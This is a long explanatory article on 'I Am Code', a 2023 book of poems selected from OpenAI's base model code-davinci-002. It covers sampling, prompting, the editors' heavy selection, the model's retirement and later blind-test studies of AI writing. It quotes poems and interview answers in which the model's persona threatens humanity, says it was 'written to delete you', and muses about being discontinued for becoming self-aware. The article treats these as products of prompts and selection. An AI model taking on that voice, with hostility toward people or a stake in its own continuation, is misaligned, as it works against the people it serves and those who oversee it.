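# I Am Code: the 2023 book of poems by OpenAI's code-davinci-002

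## The model and the first poems, April to June 2022

*I Am Code: An Artificial Intelligence Speaks* is a book of poems generated by code-davinci-002, a language model from the American company OpenAI. The technology site Gizmodo put the number of poems at 87. Three friends chose them: Brent Katz, a journalist and podcast producer; Simon Rich, a humorist and screenwriter; and Josh Morgenthau, who runs his family's farm. Hachette published the book in the United States on 1 August 2023. Many of the poems have an AI as their first-person speaker, and that speaker is often miserable, resentful of the people who made it, or threatening. On its sales page, *I Am Code* (2023), Hachette Book Group describes the book as a "cautionary tale" and an "autobiographical thriller" whose author is the AI itself.

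Whether "autobiographical" is a fair word depends largely on what kind of program code-davinci-002 was and what people typed into it. The first poems date from the spring of 2022, some months before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would follow. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. Because each new token becomes part of the text the model continues, an odd word in the second line of a poem can affect everything after it.

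Users can adjust how adventurous the draw is. The setting is the temperature, T, and it enters at the point where scores become probabilities. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score/T), or in full, for token i with score s:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

If the model is choosing among only three tokens, their probabilities at T = 1 might be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Lowering T to 0.7 widens the gaps between their scores, and the probabilities become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The least likely token loses nearly half its chance of being chosen. If these probabilities applied at every step of a 256-token poem, which wouldn't happen in a real one, that token would appear about 14 times instead of about 26. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time. Raising T above 1 makes the probabilities more even and the text stranger.

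Hachette Book Group's author biography of code-davinci-002 consists largely of the settings the editors used. They "almost always" set the temperature to 0.7 and the maximum length to 256 tokens, and left everything else at its default. In English, 256 tokens is somewhat under 200 words, and a poem that had not ended by then broke off.

That cap applied only to the output. A second limit covered the prompt and output together. In *Clarification for max_tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted the company's rule as 2,048 tokens for most models and 4,096 for the newest. Even the lower limit left nearly 1,800 tokens for the prompt, enough for a fair number of short poems. The editors later used that space to show the model samples of what they wanted.

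### What kind of model code-davinci-002 was

OpenAI announced code-davinci-002 together with text-davinci-002. The first was the latest version of Codex, the company's family of models for writing computer code, and the second was the latest version of GPT-3, its general language model. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code*, a 2023 paper, dates the release to 15 March 2022. OpenAI's help pages listed June 2021 as the training data cut-off for both models.

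The difference in training between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 mattered more than the difference between code and prose that their names suggest. Code-davinci-002 was a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. Given the words "Write a poem about the sea", a base model may well continue with a second homework assignment, because many web pages list one assignment after another. Text-davinci-002 had also gone through assistant tuning, which is further training, often on human ratings, that makes a base model follow instructions and behave politely.

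According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), code-davinci-002 was the base of OpenAI's whole GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI tuned it to make text-davinci-002. The company used demonstrations written by people and model outputs that human raters had scored seven out of seven. For the next model, text-davinci-003, it used reinforcement learning, in which a separate model learns from people's comparisons how to score outputs, and the language model learns to earn higher scores. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was also tuned from a model in the series.

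In *code explanation examples*, part of a collection of recipes for programmers, OpenAI warned that it had not trained code-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and that users would usually need examples or some other structure to steer it. A general guide in the same collection describes ways to prompt a language model. A user can state what they want, write the beginning of it and let the model finish, or show the model samples. Stating what you want is the least effective of these with a base model. The friends' prompts relied on beginnings and, increasingly, on samples.

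The editors noticed how different the model was from ChatGPT, but their explanation was only partly right. In the extract that Daily Maverick published as *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, Morgenthau calls code-davinci-002 "raw and unhinged", and the editors guess in the book that OpenAI may have seen no need to smooth its edges because it was meant for code rather than prose. OpenAI did give instruction training only to its text models, not to Codex. But the output was raw because the model lacked that training, not because it had learned to code. Microsoft's *Codex models and Azure OpenAI Service*, documentation for the cloud service through which Microsoft offered the models, describes Codex as a descendant of GPT-3 trained on natural language as well as billions of lines of code. When OpenAI tuned code-davinci-002 itself, the result was text-davinci-002, which followed instructions.

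Morgenthau compares the ChatGPT models to star pupils and code-davinci-002 to a "dropout savant". "Dropout" is inaccurate because code-davinci-002 was the model before OpenAI gave it the further training that the ChatGPT models received. Hachette's description of it as an "early, raw version" of the model behind ChatGPT is closer than Gizmodo's "ChatGPT's brother". Gizmodo also wrongly calls it a chatbot, though it did not answer users by default.

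### The wedding

Dan Selsam, a computer scientist who then worked at OpenAI, had known Rich since kindergarten. On 30 April 2022 they were both groomsmen at a friend's wedding. Rich described the day in *That Other Guy*, an episode of the American radio programme *This American Life*. He said the wedding party was in a Marriott lobby, struggling with their bow ties, when Selsam opened a laptop and insisted that they look. The screen showed a white box with a cursor in it.

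The friends asked for a poem, and Selsam asked in whose style. They chose the English poet Philip Larkin because they all liked him and knew his work. Selsam pressed a key, and a poem appeared within about a second. It was close enough to Larkin's style that they suspected he had written it, so they searched the web for its first line and found nothing.

Rich took this to mean that the poem was an original work. The search showed only that one line was not on any page the search engine had indexed. Later phrases could still have been copied, since language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. But if the whole poem had been copied from so famous a poet, the search would probably have found it. The friends' astonishment is easy to understand, because hardly anyone outside the field had seen a machine do this. Rich remembers screaming, and compares the experience to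 being shown an alien.

For the rest of the wedding they kept going back to Selsam between photographs to ask for speeches and jokes. Rich saved some of the model's headlines in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, including "Experts warn that war in Ukraine could become even more boring". The model's training data stopped eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion, so either the war came from the prompt or the joke is about the earlier fighting in the east of the country. Rich judged the headlines "sub-professional", meaning not good enough to sell but better than most people could do.

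David Kestenbaum, who reported the story for This American Life, attributed the quality of the output to the model's lack of tuning. He said tuning turns most models into "personalityless butlers". For comparison, he asked ChatGPT for *Onion* headlines and got one about a cat declaring martial law in a living room. This compares one request to one later model with jokes that Rich had picked as worth keeping, so it illustrates the difference in tone but not how large the difference was on average.

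### From Larkin to "code-davinci-002"

After the wedding, Selsam agreed that the friends could go on experimenting, and they got access after filling out some forms. Rich told the story that June in "The New Poem-Making Machinery", a *New Yorker* piece that included a selection of the results. The blogger Ann Althouse reproduced parts of it on 22 June in *Dan pressed a button, and in less than a second* (2022). Rich wrote that he and his friends had requested poems for days and then weeks, on all sorts of subjects and in the style of whichever poets came to mind. Then, "growing greedy", they asked for an introduction to the poems by Mark Twain and a "cautionary epilogue" by George Orwell.

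The Orwell text is an early case of menace in this material, and Rich recorded what the friends had asked for. It warns that people made the AI with their own hands, that it was easy to keep down when it was small, and that it is now growing beyond their control. In the end they will have to invent something that can think faster and hold it in check. The last line is "The thing that we shall invent is called a human." By Rich's account, no one had yet thought of having the model write as itself. The friends had asked for a caution from Orwell, who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, to close a set of poems by a machine, and a grim text was the likely output from a program that predicts likely text.

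The prompts could be very short. One in the book starts "Here is a cheerful, upbeat poem by code-davinci-002", adds a subject, and leaves the model to continue. A base model continues this line as it would a heading, usually with a poem. The editors also found that asking for a poem "by" somebody worked better than asking for one "in the style of" somebody, probably because texts with Larkin's name above them are mostly by Larkin, while texts "in the style of" Larkin are mostly other people's pastiche.

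Several commenters on Althouse's blog thought that the Orwell imitation did not sound like Orwell. One of them, Balfegor, wrote of the *New Yorker* poems that the "Shakespeare" ones had more of Larkin's droll cynicism than the "Larkin" ones did. Balfegor also found that, apart from an occasional turn, the poems did not develop from stanza to stanza as Larkin's "An Arundel Tomb" does. Blog comments are weak evidence, and these readers knew from the start that a machine had written the poems. Still, the criticism is specific, and it fits the circumstances in the hotel lobby, where the friends reacted in a moment of surprise on their way to a wedding.

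The friends were tiring of imitations too. The book blogger tamaranth, in *I Am Code* (2024), quotes the editors' explanation from page 17: "There was something missing from these AI poems: the poets." Althouse had made nearly the same complaint in 2022, when she told her readers that she didn't want to read a machine's poem because there was no person behind it. Rich wrote that he and his friends had begun to think of the program as "an artist in its own right", so they decided to have it write as code-davinci-002.

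Replacing "Philip Larkin" with "code-davinci-002" in the prompt left the model with much less to go on, because it could no longer draw on a known poet's body of work. OpenAI released code-davinci-002 nine months after its training data ended, so that data can have included little or nothing about a poet, or anything else, by that name. The model had only the name itself, which is plainly that of a piece of software, and the rest of the prompt.

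"And that's when things really got weird," Rich told This American Life. In the Daily Maverick extract, Morgenthau writes that by the summer some of the poems were benign or made no sense, and many were bleak. His example, from a request to write about "how it feels about humans", opens with "they forgot about me", repeats "my creator is dead" line after line, and then repeats "HELP ME". Morgenthau found it disturbing. Much of the poem's air of desperation comes from the repetition, which base models tend to fall into because each repeated line becomes part of the text to be continued and makes another repetition more likely. A temperature of 0.7 adds to this by making the likeliest token even more likely.

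Selsam had enjoyed the imitations and had one framed in his office at OpenAI. He was less comfortable with the poems in the model's own name, especially once his friends began to call it an author. He told them, on an encrypted messaging app he had insisted they use, that many people thought it extremely important for the industry that AI be considered "merely a tool" and that people hold the copyright in whatever they make with it. He thought the risk to his reputation was too great and stopped working on the poems, while Katz, Morgenthau and Rich continued without him.

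## How the book was made and what its poems say, summer 2022 to March 2023

By August 2022 Morgenthau was reading hundreds of new poems a day. In the Daily Maverick extract he describes reading them late at night while his wife looked on with growing concern. Two themes recurred in the poems, the speaker's suffering as an AI unable to feel love or experience a sunset, and its mixed feelings about the humans who had made it. The friends were used to cheerful assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and they wanted more poems like these. That autumn they decided to treat the model as an author and help it compile "a collection of its dark and troubling poetry", so they had settled on a dark book before they began to put one together.

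### How the prompts changed

The one-line prompts of the spring had given varied results. Two poems in Rich's *New Yorker* selection came from the same line, "Here is a poem by code-davinci-002 about itself and its desires". The speaker wants to be free of "humans and their petty concerns" in one poem, and to do its job "and to be loved" in the other.

For the book they put much more into the prompt. According to This American Life, they gave the model poems it had already written in the style of great poets they liked, and told it to keep going in its own voice. They also told it to write about joys, hardships and existential worries, but "above all" about "its ambivalence about the human world it was born into" and the roles people expected it to serve.

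That instruction set much of the speaker's character before the model wrote a word. It presupposes that the model was born, has hardships and serves other people's purposes, so a continuation that fitted the prompt would need a speaker like that. The instruction also lists joys, but the phrase "above all" applies to the ambivalence.

As poems came in, the editors told the model what they liked about them and encouraged it to write about themes the editors found interesting. Later they dropped the comments and, Morgenthau writes, "simply told it which of its poems we liked best" and asked for more like those.

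He describes all this as an editor's feedback to an author, but the model itself did not change. The technique is example prompting, which means placing sample texts in the prompt so that the model continues in the same vein. Public Seminar's *Who's Afraid of the Large Language Model* (2024) explains it with a prompt that contains "The City" by Cavafy and "Some Trees" by John Ashbery, followed by the title of a Wallace Stevens poem that does not exist. The model predicts the missing poem from what it has learned about Stevens, but the critic also finds Cavafy in the result, because Cavafy was in the prompt. By the same logic, the voice that the editors called the model's own started from imitations of poets they admired.

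The model kept no memory between requests, so the editors' praise for a poem could affect later poems only if they included the poem or the praise in a later prompt. The model defined a probability for every possible continuation, $p(\text{poem} \mid \text{prompt})$, and the editors could change only the prompt. In *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer gave the limit for code-davinci as about 8,000 tokens and mentioned using prompts of more than 5,000. A prompt of that size could hold some 30 poems of the maximum length the editors allowed.

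The effect was still cumulative, because the editors picked their favourites from each batch, put those into a later prompt and picked again from what came back. Dog breeders similarly shape a breed over generations without designing any individual puppy. The later method, which used favourites without comments, was probably the stronger form of steering, since a base model follows samples more reliably than instructions. The editors thought of it as the more hands-off method.

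### Eighty-seven poems out of thousands

The editors had a rule not to trim, combine, rewrite or revise any poem, so each poem in the book is a single, unbroken piece of output. The rule did not limit how many poems they could throw away.

They threw away nearly all of the poems. Katz, in *I Am the Only One Who Should Recite Them*, estimates that the three read between ten and twenty thousand. The book prints 87, or between 0.4 and 0.9 per cent. Gizmodo's *Listen to Werner Herzog Read a Book of AI Poetry* reports that the model wrote only "hundreds" of poems, which can't be right if Morgenthau was reading hundreds a day.

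Rich had estimated in the *New Yorker* that about 90 per cent of the output was boring, repetitive or plagiarised. If that still held, the editors chose the book's 87 poems from between 1,000 and 2,000 decent ones. A type of poem that made up 1 per cent of the output would have given them 100 to 200 examples, more than enough to fill the book. *I Am Code* is therefore weak evidence of how often the model wrote hostile verse, and the only other evidence is the editors' recollection. Katz, who read thousands of poems that were never published, remembers them as "for the most part, tortured and dark". But the prompts that produced them asked for ambivalence and, increasingly, contained the editors' favourites.

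### A life story in five chapters

Hachette prints a summary of the book in the model's words. The first chapter is about the model's birth, the second about its alienation among humans, and the third about its awakening as an artist. The fourth is about its vendetta against mankind for failing to recognise its genius. In the fifth, it tries to make peace with "the species I will undoubtedly replace".

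The editors arranged the poems in an order that takes the speaker from innocence to bitterness and then to a truce. Katz says they collected the best and "most telling" poems into "what seemed to us like a poetic autobiography". The model had no memory between requests, so a grievance in one poem could not carry over to the next, and the poems about birth need not have been generated before the poems about revenge.

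The Eliane Benisti agency's fact sheet *I AM CODE* includes a longer version of the model's summary, which describes code-davinci-002 as less creatively restricted than ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT 17 months after code-davinci-002's training data ended, so the comparison almost certainly came from something the editors put in the prompt. The summary also ranks the model above its predecessor, code-davinci-001, for being free of "the form of metered poetry". This makes no sense, since the predecessor was also a model for writing code and had no special tie to metre. The summary seems to mix information from the editors with invented claims, all in the same confident tone.

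### The poems

In "The Day I was Born", one of the birth poems, the speaker remembers "the cold loneliness of water" and an emptiness where it should have been, then shapes itself "like a fish". The poem could be about an embryo until its last sentence, where the phrase "eternal sea of code" identifies the speaker as a program.

"The Horror of Algorithms", also from the part of the book about birth, is more obviously about a machine. The speaker stretches its "electrical limbs like a spider in the darkness" and says that it is alive, thinks and feels. Then it becomes less sure of itself and asks what it would mean for an algorithm to be more than code. It sees human faces that are "strange and foreign" but recognises them. The poem ends by calling these people something like family, and little in it is frightening apart from the title and the spider image.

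"The Only Thing I Know About Scientists" is a well-timed joke. A scientist asks the speaker who it is, and it answers, "I'm a dog in front of my master". This sounds like a bitter metaphor until the scientist smiles and throws a stick, which the speaker fetches. The ending can be read as humiliation or contentment, and the poem is better for the ambiguity.

The most aggressive of the poems that This American Life broadcast is written in capitals and attacks the speaker's editors. The speaker asks why they delete its poems and why they "edit me so". It calls them "American idiots", describes their word as "blah, blah, blah" and its own as greatness, and eventually tells them that it "was written to delete you". The accusation of editing is false, given the editors' rule, but the one about deletion is fair. The model had no record of either. A slighted poet in a poem would complain about editors,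 and the model would have been even more likely to write such a complaint if the prompt contained editorial comments.

This poem is also very funny. Katz quotes it as an example of lines that make a reader queasy, starting with "ALL OF HUMANITY WILL KNEEL DOWN TO ME" and skipping to "YOU HAVE BEEN WARNED". His ellipsis omits the joke that humanity will also kneel to "the Chicken Soup for the Soul", a series of American inspirational books. He does keep the next line, "YOU HAVE BEEN WARPED", which is hard to read as a serious threat.

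The poem about the dead creator, by contrast, is not funny. It repeats three lines to make 18, and all its drama comes from a single change, from flat statement in lower case to plea in capitals.

Katz explains that another poem, "[being alone with yourself and trying to hide it]", consists of the numeral 1 repeated with different spacing. The radio programme described it as all ones and zeros, but that is true only of the audiobook, in which the German film director Werner Herzog read the spaces as "zero". The poem suggests loneliness only because of its title, which makes the uneven gaps between the ones look like somebody keeping their distance.

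"I Am a Sesamoid Bone" is named after a type of small, round bone, found in the hand among other places. It begins as a prayer by a gadget that fears replacement: "Please do not sell me on eBay". After that the machine mostly disappears. The speaker is a sweet potato, a jackdaw that steals a coin every morning, a baby bird, a rolling pin and a bone "fit only for kissing". The speaker lies naked on the pavement and asks someone to love it and pick it up. The comparisons are too strange to be clichés, and together they don't describe a robot or any other single thing. Rich ended the broadcast with the poem because he thought it was beautiful.

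The gentlest of these poems is on page 109, and tamaranth reproduced it. The speaker says it knew nothing when it was born and sometimes still knows nothing. "Something happens inside a computer", and then it makes some poetry, but it isn't sure how this happens or what poetry is for. This describes a language model more accurately than anything in the vendetta chapter. The ending is less accurate, because the speaker says that when poetry happens "I know a little more", whereas code-davinci-002 learned nothing from writing one poem that it could use in the next.

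Katz also mentions some lighter or softer poems. One is an imagined commercial for a poetry machine, which Herzog tried reading like a carnival barker. "A birthday poem" changes tone in its last line, where the speaker asks for gentleness "as I learn the ways of this world". So the book has more moods than its reputation as a set of threats suggests, even though the editors looked for dark material.

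### Who wrote them

After Selsam withdrew over the question of authorship, Morgenthau emailed OpenAI to ask why it was so taboo to say that code-davinci-002 had written poems. He never got an answer. On the company's website he found a policy that people using its AI "must take ultimate responsibility" for anything they publish with it. He read this as protection against liability, reasoning that if the model could be an author, OpenAI might have to answer for any offensive or plagiarised text the model produced. He compared the policy to the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people, though as a business owner he also understood the policy.

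The policy does not really settle who wrote the poems, because a publisher can be responsible for text that someone else wrote, as a newspaper is for its readers' letters.

The editors say they influenced the poems but are "not convinced we wrote them". They say they were more hands-off than most editors. Rich joked that if writing books were this easy he would be more prolific than Joyce Carol Oates, and all three say the work felt like reading. They have a good case as far as the sentences go, since none of them came up with the jackdaw or the stick.

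The case is much weaker for the voice. Ordinary editors do not set the author's subject, read more than a hundred poems for each one they print, and then give the author only the poems they chose to work from. Morgenthau comes close to conceding this after a conversation with Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he said publicly that its LaMDA model was sentient. Lemoine suggested that the poet was one of many possible voices in the model. Such a voice is a persona, a character that a model produces in response to a prompt or to training. Morgenthau grants that if the three had kept the most upbeat poems and fed those back, they might have got a different poet and a different book, but he maintains that they would still have been only its editors. But if different samples produce a different author, the editors made a large contribution by choosing the author.

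### OpenAI closes the model

The book was days from its copyediting deadline when OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing code-davinci-002. The editors date the announcement to 21 March 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, dates it to 20 March and the shutdown to three days later. The announcement dates may differ only because of the hour at which people saw the news. jkronand (2023), a Twitter user preparing a tutorial that relied on the model, posted at 5:47 a.m. Universal Time on 21 March, when it was still the evening of the 20th in California.

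Developers copied OpenAI's email to customers into the *Who is still using Codex?* thread. The company wrote that Codex had been a free, limited beta since 2021, that its newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding, and that the change would let it invest more in its latest models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reports that Logan Kilpatrick, speaking for OpenAI, made a similar point to critics and added that Codex had had "heavy rate limits from the get go". Tamaranth thinks capacity and cost were the likely reasons.

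None of these explanations involves poetry. On the radio, Kestenbaum mentioned the poems about killing humans just before he discussed the shutdown, but said he did not know of any connection between the two. There is no evidence of one. OpenAI retired code-davinci-002 together with three other Codex models, which had no part in the book.

The protests came from people who used the model for research. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts, whose results other researchers would no longer be able to check. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the three days' notice "a major strategic misstep". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon partly reversed the decision. "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model", he wrote, and promised to keep it available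 to researchers. Researchers had to apply, and those OpenAI approved got access for "a limited period of time".

The editors wrote in a postscript that the company had exiled the model instead of executing it. Rich remembered Selsam using the word "execute". The editors applied for access, but Rich said in the 2024 broadcast that he did not have it. The model was still running on 2 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) recorded a fault of about 15 minutes. That July, OpenAI listed it among the base models due to shut down on 4 January 2024. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* gave existing customers of its cloud service until 14 June 2024.

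The friends began soon after the wedding on 30 April 2022, and notice of the closure came almost eleven months after the wedding. Gizmodo's figure of ten months of prompting fits these dates much better than This American Life's statement that word of the closure came about six months after the friends got access. The six-month figure may come from the time between the decision to make a book and the shutdown, which was roughly that long.

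### The last interview

When the friends heard the news, they hurried to generate more poems. They also interviewed the model about the closure and the forthcoming book. The interview is not in *I Am Code*, but Rich read parts of it to Kestenbaum, and This American Life broadcast them in 2024.

The answers range from solemn to silly. The speaker considers itself alive but not human. Asked whether it has a soul, it replies, "No, I have a mind." It hopes that in twenty years the book will have made enough money for it to buy new shoes. It also claims that its creators forced it to read Shakespeare, that it disliked poetry and was horrified to have to write some, and that writing then set its thoughts free. This resembles the story in the book's third chapter.

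Rich read out the questions and answers but not any text that came before them in the prompt. The questions alone revealed a good deal. "Why were you discontinued?", for example, revealed that the model had been discontinued. The speaker first answers that "they say" it wrote too many poems and used too much computing time and money, then offers its own theory that it became self-aware. The model had no access to OpenAI's reasons. Money is a reasonable guess at why a company might drop a product, while the theory about self-awareness resembles what a robot in a story would say.

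The friends also asked code-davinci-002 how it now felt about its creators. The speaker is disappointed, mainly because less talented androids "who have been allowed to go on existing" do not work as hard at their poetry. A few sentences later the disappointment has passed, and the speaker says it has had a good life and is happy that its children will accomplish far more than it did.

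## Publication, the editors' warnings and the critics, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002, the book's named author, from general use more than four months before the book came out. Hachette's sales page credits the poems to the model and lists the three friends as editors, and the model's biography ends "This is its first book." The editors' biographies begin "Prior to the invention of AI" and end "For now."

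Alongside these jokes, the publishers printed a warning that they seem to have meant seriously. In its press release, *Werner Herzog Voices an A.I. in I AM CODE Audiobook Production* (2023), Hachette said that AI "may not be aligned with humanity's best interests". In AI research, an "aligned" AI is one whose aims match what people want. Octopus, which published the British edition on 3 August, went further. Its cover text, which the Portobello Bookshop reproduces, expresses the hope that the book will warn readers that AI "may not be aligned with the survival of our species". The Benisti agency's earlier fact sheet, which dates from before Hachette had set a publication date, was milder and opens by promising "unprecedented insight into the nature of creativity, consciousness, and intelligence".

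The editors had wanted Werner Herzog for the audiobook from the beginning, and Katz directed him in a Los Angeles studio. Herzog told Katz he wanted to perform the poems like "a machine in search of its voice and its soul". He gave some of them a menace they lack in print. Katz concedes that "ME" isn't that great on the page, but Herzog's "scary snarl" made it one of his favourites. After some of the clunkier poems, Herzog said there was not much he could do with them. This American Life later played his recordings, so many people first heard the poems in his performance.

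### Rich's essay in TIME

On 4 August 2023 TIME published an essay by Rich, "I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares". Hollywood's writers were on strike, and friends on the picket lines had told Rich that they had tried ChatGPT, thought it was bad, and so weren't afraid of AI. Rich answered that OpenAI had much more powerful programs that the public could not use, and that these "seem to want to murder humans". He wrote that ChatGPT was a poor writer by design because OpenAI had trained it to be safe. He predicted that within about five years AI would beat any writer in a blind test.

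He also explained that the friends had gone to a major publisher for credibility, though they could have posted the poems online months earlier. The book had passed legal review in two countries and both an internal and an external fact check. A fact-checker could confirm that the model had produced the poems, but not that anyone held the opinions of mankind expressed in them.

The essay overstates the evidence for hidden, stronger models. Code-davinci-002 was never secret, since OpenAI had let outside developers use it for free for a year. Rich's other example is a program he calls "base4". He ends the essay with an accomplished story it wrote, in which a hole spreads through an office building, nobody may mention it, and the staff are eventually fired for protesting. The name suggests that base4 was the base model of GPT-4. If so, OpenAI was withholding the untuned version of a model whose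 tuned version had been on sale since March 2023. Rich was right, though, that the jokes were getting better. On This American Life he read out headlines from a newer unreleased model, including "Man killed by train had a lot on his mind", and thought some of them good enough for *The Onion*.

In the essay, Rich prints five headlines and asks readers which came from *The Onion* and which from code-davinci-002. All five are by the model. In one, the budget of a Batman film swells because the director insists on using the real Batman. Another is about a shelter dog whose story "Will Inspire You to Open a New Tab and Visit Another Website". The quiz proves little, because it includes no human headlines for comparison and Rich does not say how many others he rejected. He wrote that he wasn't sure he could beat these jokes, but on the radio the following year he called the model's headlines "sub-professional".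 One headline, about the war in Ukraine, appears in both the essay and the broadcast. Nikcevic (2024), in *As an aspiring screenwriter, AI comedy is good but not good enough*, tried four of the five on readers of Dartmouth College's student newspaper.

Rich wrote that the programs talk about murder "a lot, even when you ask them to be nice". His best example is a poem written in response to a request for a cheerful, upbeat poem about humans, in which the speaker calls itself a god with "the power to end your world". But the *New Yorker* selection of June 2022 has ten poems in the model's own name, and none of them mentions killing anybody. In one, robots rule the Earth with an iron fist after the humans are gone. In others, the speaker makes a sunset for the reader or hopes to stay friends with them. The magazine credited the selection to both code-davinci-002 and the tuned text-davinci-002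 without specifying which model wrote each poem, so the friendliest poems may be the tuned model's work. By 2024 Rich accepted that the science fiction in the training data probably explained the threats.

The British publicity quotes Rich as less worried about AI taking his job than about "AI wanting to kill me". The essay, however, has only two sentences on murder, and most of the rest is about jobs. He had feared for his work from the start, wondering in the *New Yorker* whether that piece would be the last thing he ever published, while Katz and Morgenthau expected writers to use AI as musicians had used electric guitars and sampling. A year later Katz was alarmed too. In an interview that Gizmodo quoted, he said the book had become "less of an experiment and more of an urgent expose", and he told readers of his article about Herzog that his biggest fear was an accident, "like an AI Chernobyl".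 Herzog worried about a digital Iron Curtain, with AI sealing East and West into separate realities, but had little fear that AI would replace artists.

### Does tuning make a model write badly?

Rich thought ChatGPT was dull because OpenAI had spent a lot of time and money making it "as predictable, conformist, and non-threatening as possible". The evidence supports him on predictability. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, examined 50 poems that ChatGPT-3.5 had written for an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. The prompts asked for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. One "Chaucer" poem was just the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 poems, 47 alternate stressed and unstressed syllables and 43 use the simplest rhyme schemes. Davis found no resemblance to the poets' styles except in the sonnets imitating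 Shakespeare.

ChatGPT-3.5 belonged to the same family of models as code-davinci-002, which had written an imitation of Larkin that the three friends took for a real poem of his. The contrast fits Rich's explanation, but the comparison is uneven because Porter and Machery used the first five poems ChatGPT wrote for each poet, whereas the friends were recalling a poem that had succeeded.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) is the better test because it compares base and tuned models. People ranked sets of 15 poems in four contests. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest but never the most pleasant one. It won one contest on overall preference, but its poems had the worst median rank on that measure, 10.5 out of 15. On a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, the agreement between originality and preference was −0.08,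 so readers hardly rewarded originality. The agreement between pleasantness and preference was 0.34.

These results suggest that "on purpose" is only half right. OpenAI wanted an agreeable assistant, but the dull verse was probably a side effect. If the people who rate a model's answers like pleasant poems, assistant tuning is likely to teach it to write them. The typical tuned poem also pleased people more than the typical base-model poem did, so tuning does not make the poems worse in every sense. But there were only four contests, and the judges disagreed a good deal about the base model's work.

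The low median and the single win also help to explain why the friends were so impressed. Suppose a reader scores every poem, and a model's scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures their spread. The expected score of the best of 100 poems is then roughly

$$\mu + 2.5\,\sigma$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tuned model's poems average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a base model's average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The tuned model's best poem in a hundred scores about 7.3 and the base model's about 7.8, even though nearly all of the base model's other poems are worse than the tuned model's average. People who ask ChatGPT for a poem usually read the first one. The editors of *I Am Code* read more than a hundred for each poem they printed, which is close to the ideal way to use a model whose quality varies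 widely.

### The blind taste test

Rich's five-year forecast in the essay runs to August 2028. He has kept to that date. The July 2024 New York Times profile *If A.I. Is Coming for Comedy Writers, Simon Rich Is Ready* gives his forecast as four years.

Porter and Machery's experiment, also from 2024, was an early sign that he might be right, at least about the general public. Participants who tried to tell five real poems by a named poet from five imitations did slightly worse than chance. Others rated poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and wit, without guessing who wrote them, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. Few of these people knew much about poetry, and 90.4 per cent read it a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggested that participants liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Davis agreed, but thought the poems had almost no original phrases.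 He also objected to calling them "indistinguishable" from human work, because a simple rule about stanzas and rhymes sorts about 88 per cent of them correctly. The participants could have used the same rule if they had known what ChatGPT's poems usually look like.

Later experiments used newer models and, in one case, expert judges. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of excerpts, making 10,920 judgments. When the researchers used only prompts to steer the models, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts by a factor of six for style and eight for quality. The other readers had no clear preference on style but favoured the AI on quality, choosing its excerpts in 50 to 62 per cent of trials, depending on the model.

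The general readers barely agreed with one another, however. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar divide in five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 judges. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story develops its themes and varies its rhetoric. A blind test can therefore give opposite results depending on who takes it.

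But the experts' verdict applied only to prompting. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* found that when researchers trained the models further on books, readers preferred the models' output to the work of expert human writers. This matters for Rich's forecast because it suggests that the weakness the experts noticed came from how the models were set up, not from a fixed limit on what they could write.

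In August 2026 researchers at Villanova University in Pennsylvania published a larger test in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. It had 1,682 readers and six stories, three written by people and three that an AI had generated from those, according to The Beijing News's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* that people struggled to tell them apart and often rated the AI versions higher, until they learned who had written them. The magazine that had published Rich's essay ran the headline *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) on 4 August, three years to the day after the essay appeared.

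Because the AI worked from the human stories, it did not have to think of a premise, which is a large part of a writer's job, especially in comedy. Three pairs of stories are also too few to support a claim about "any writer". Still, AI was winning blind tests judged by ordinary readers two years before Rich's deadline, so his forecast has held up much better than the claim about murder.

### Judgments of the poems

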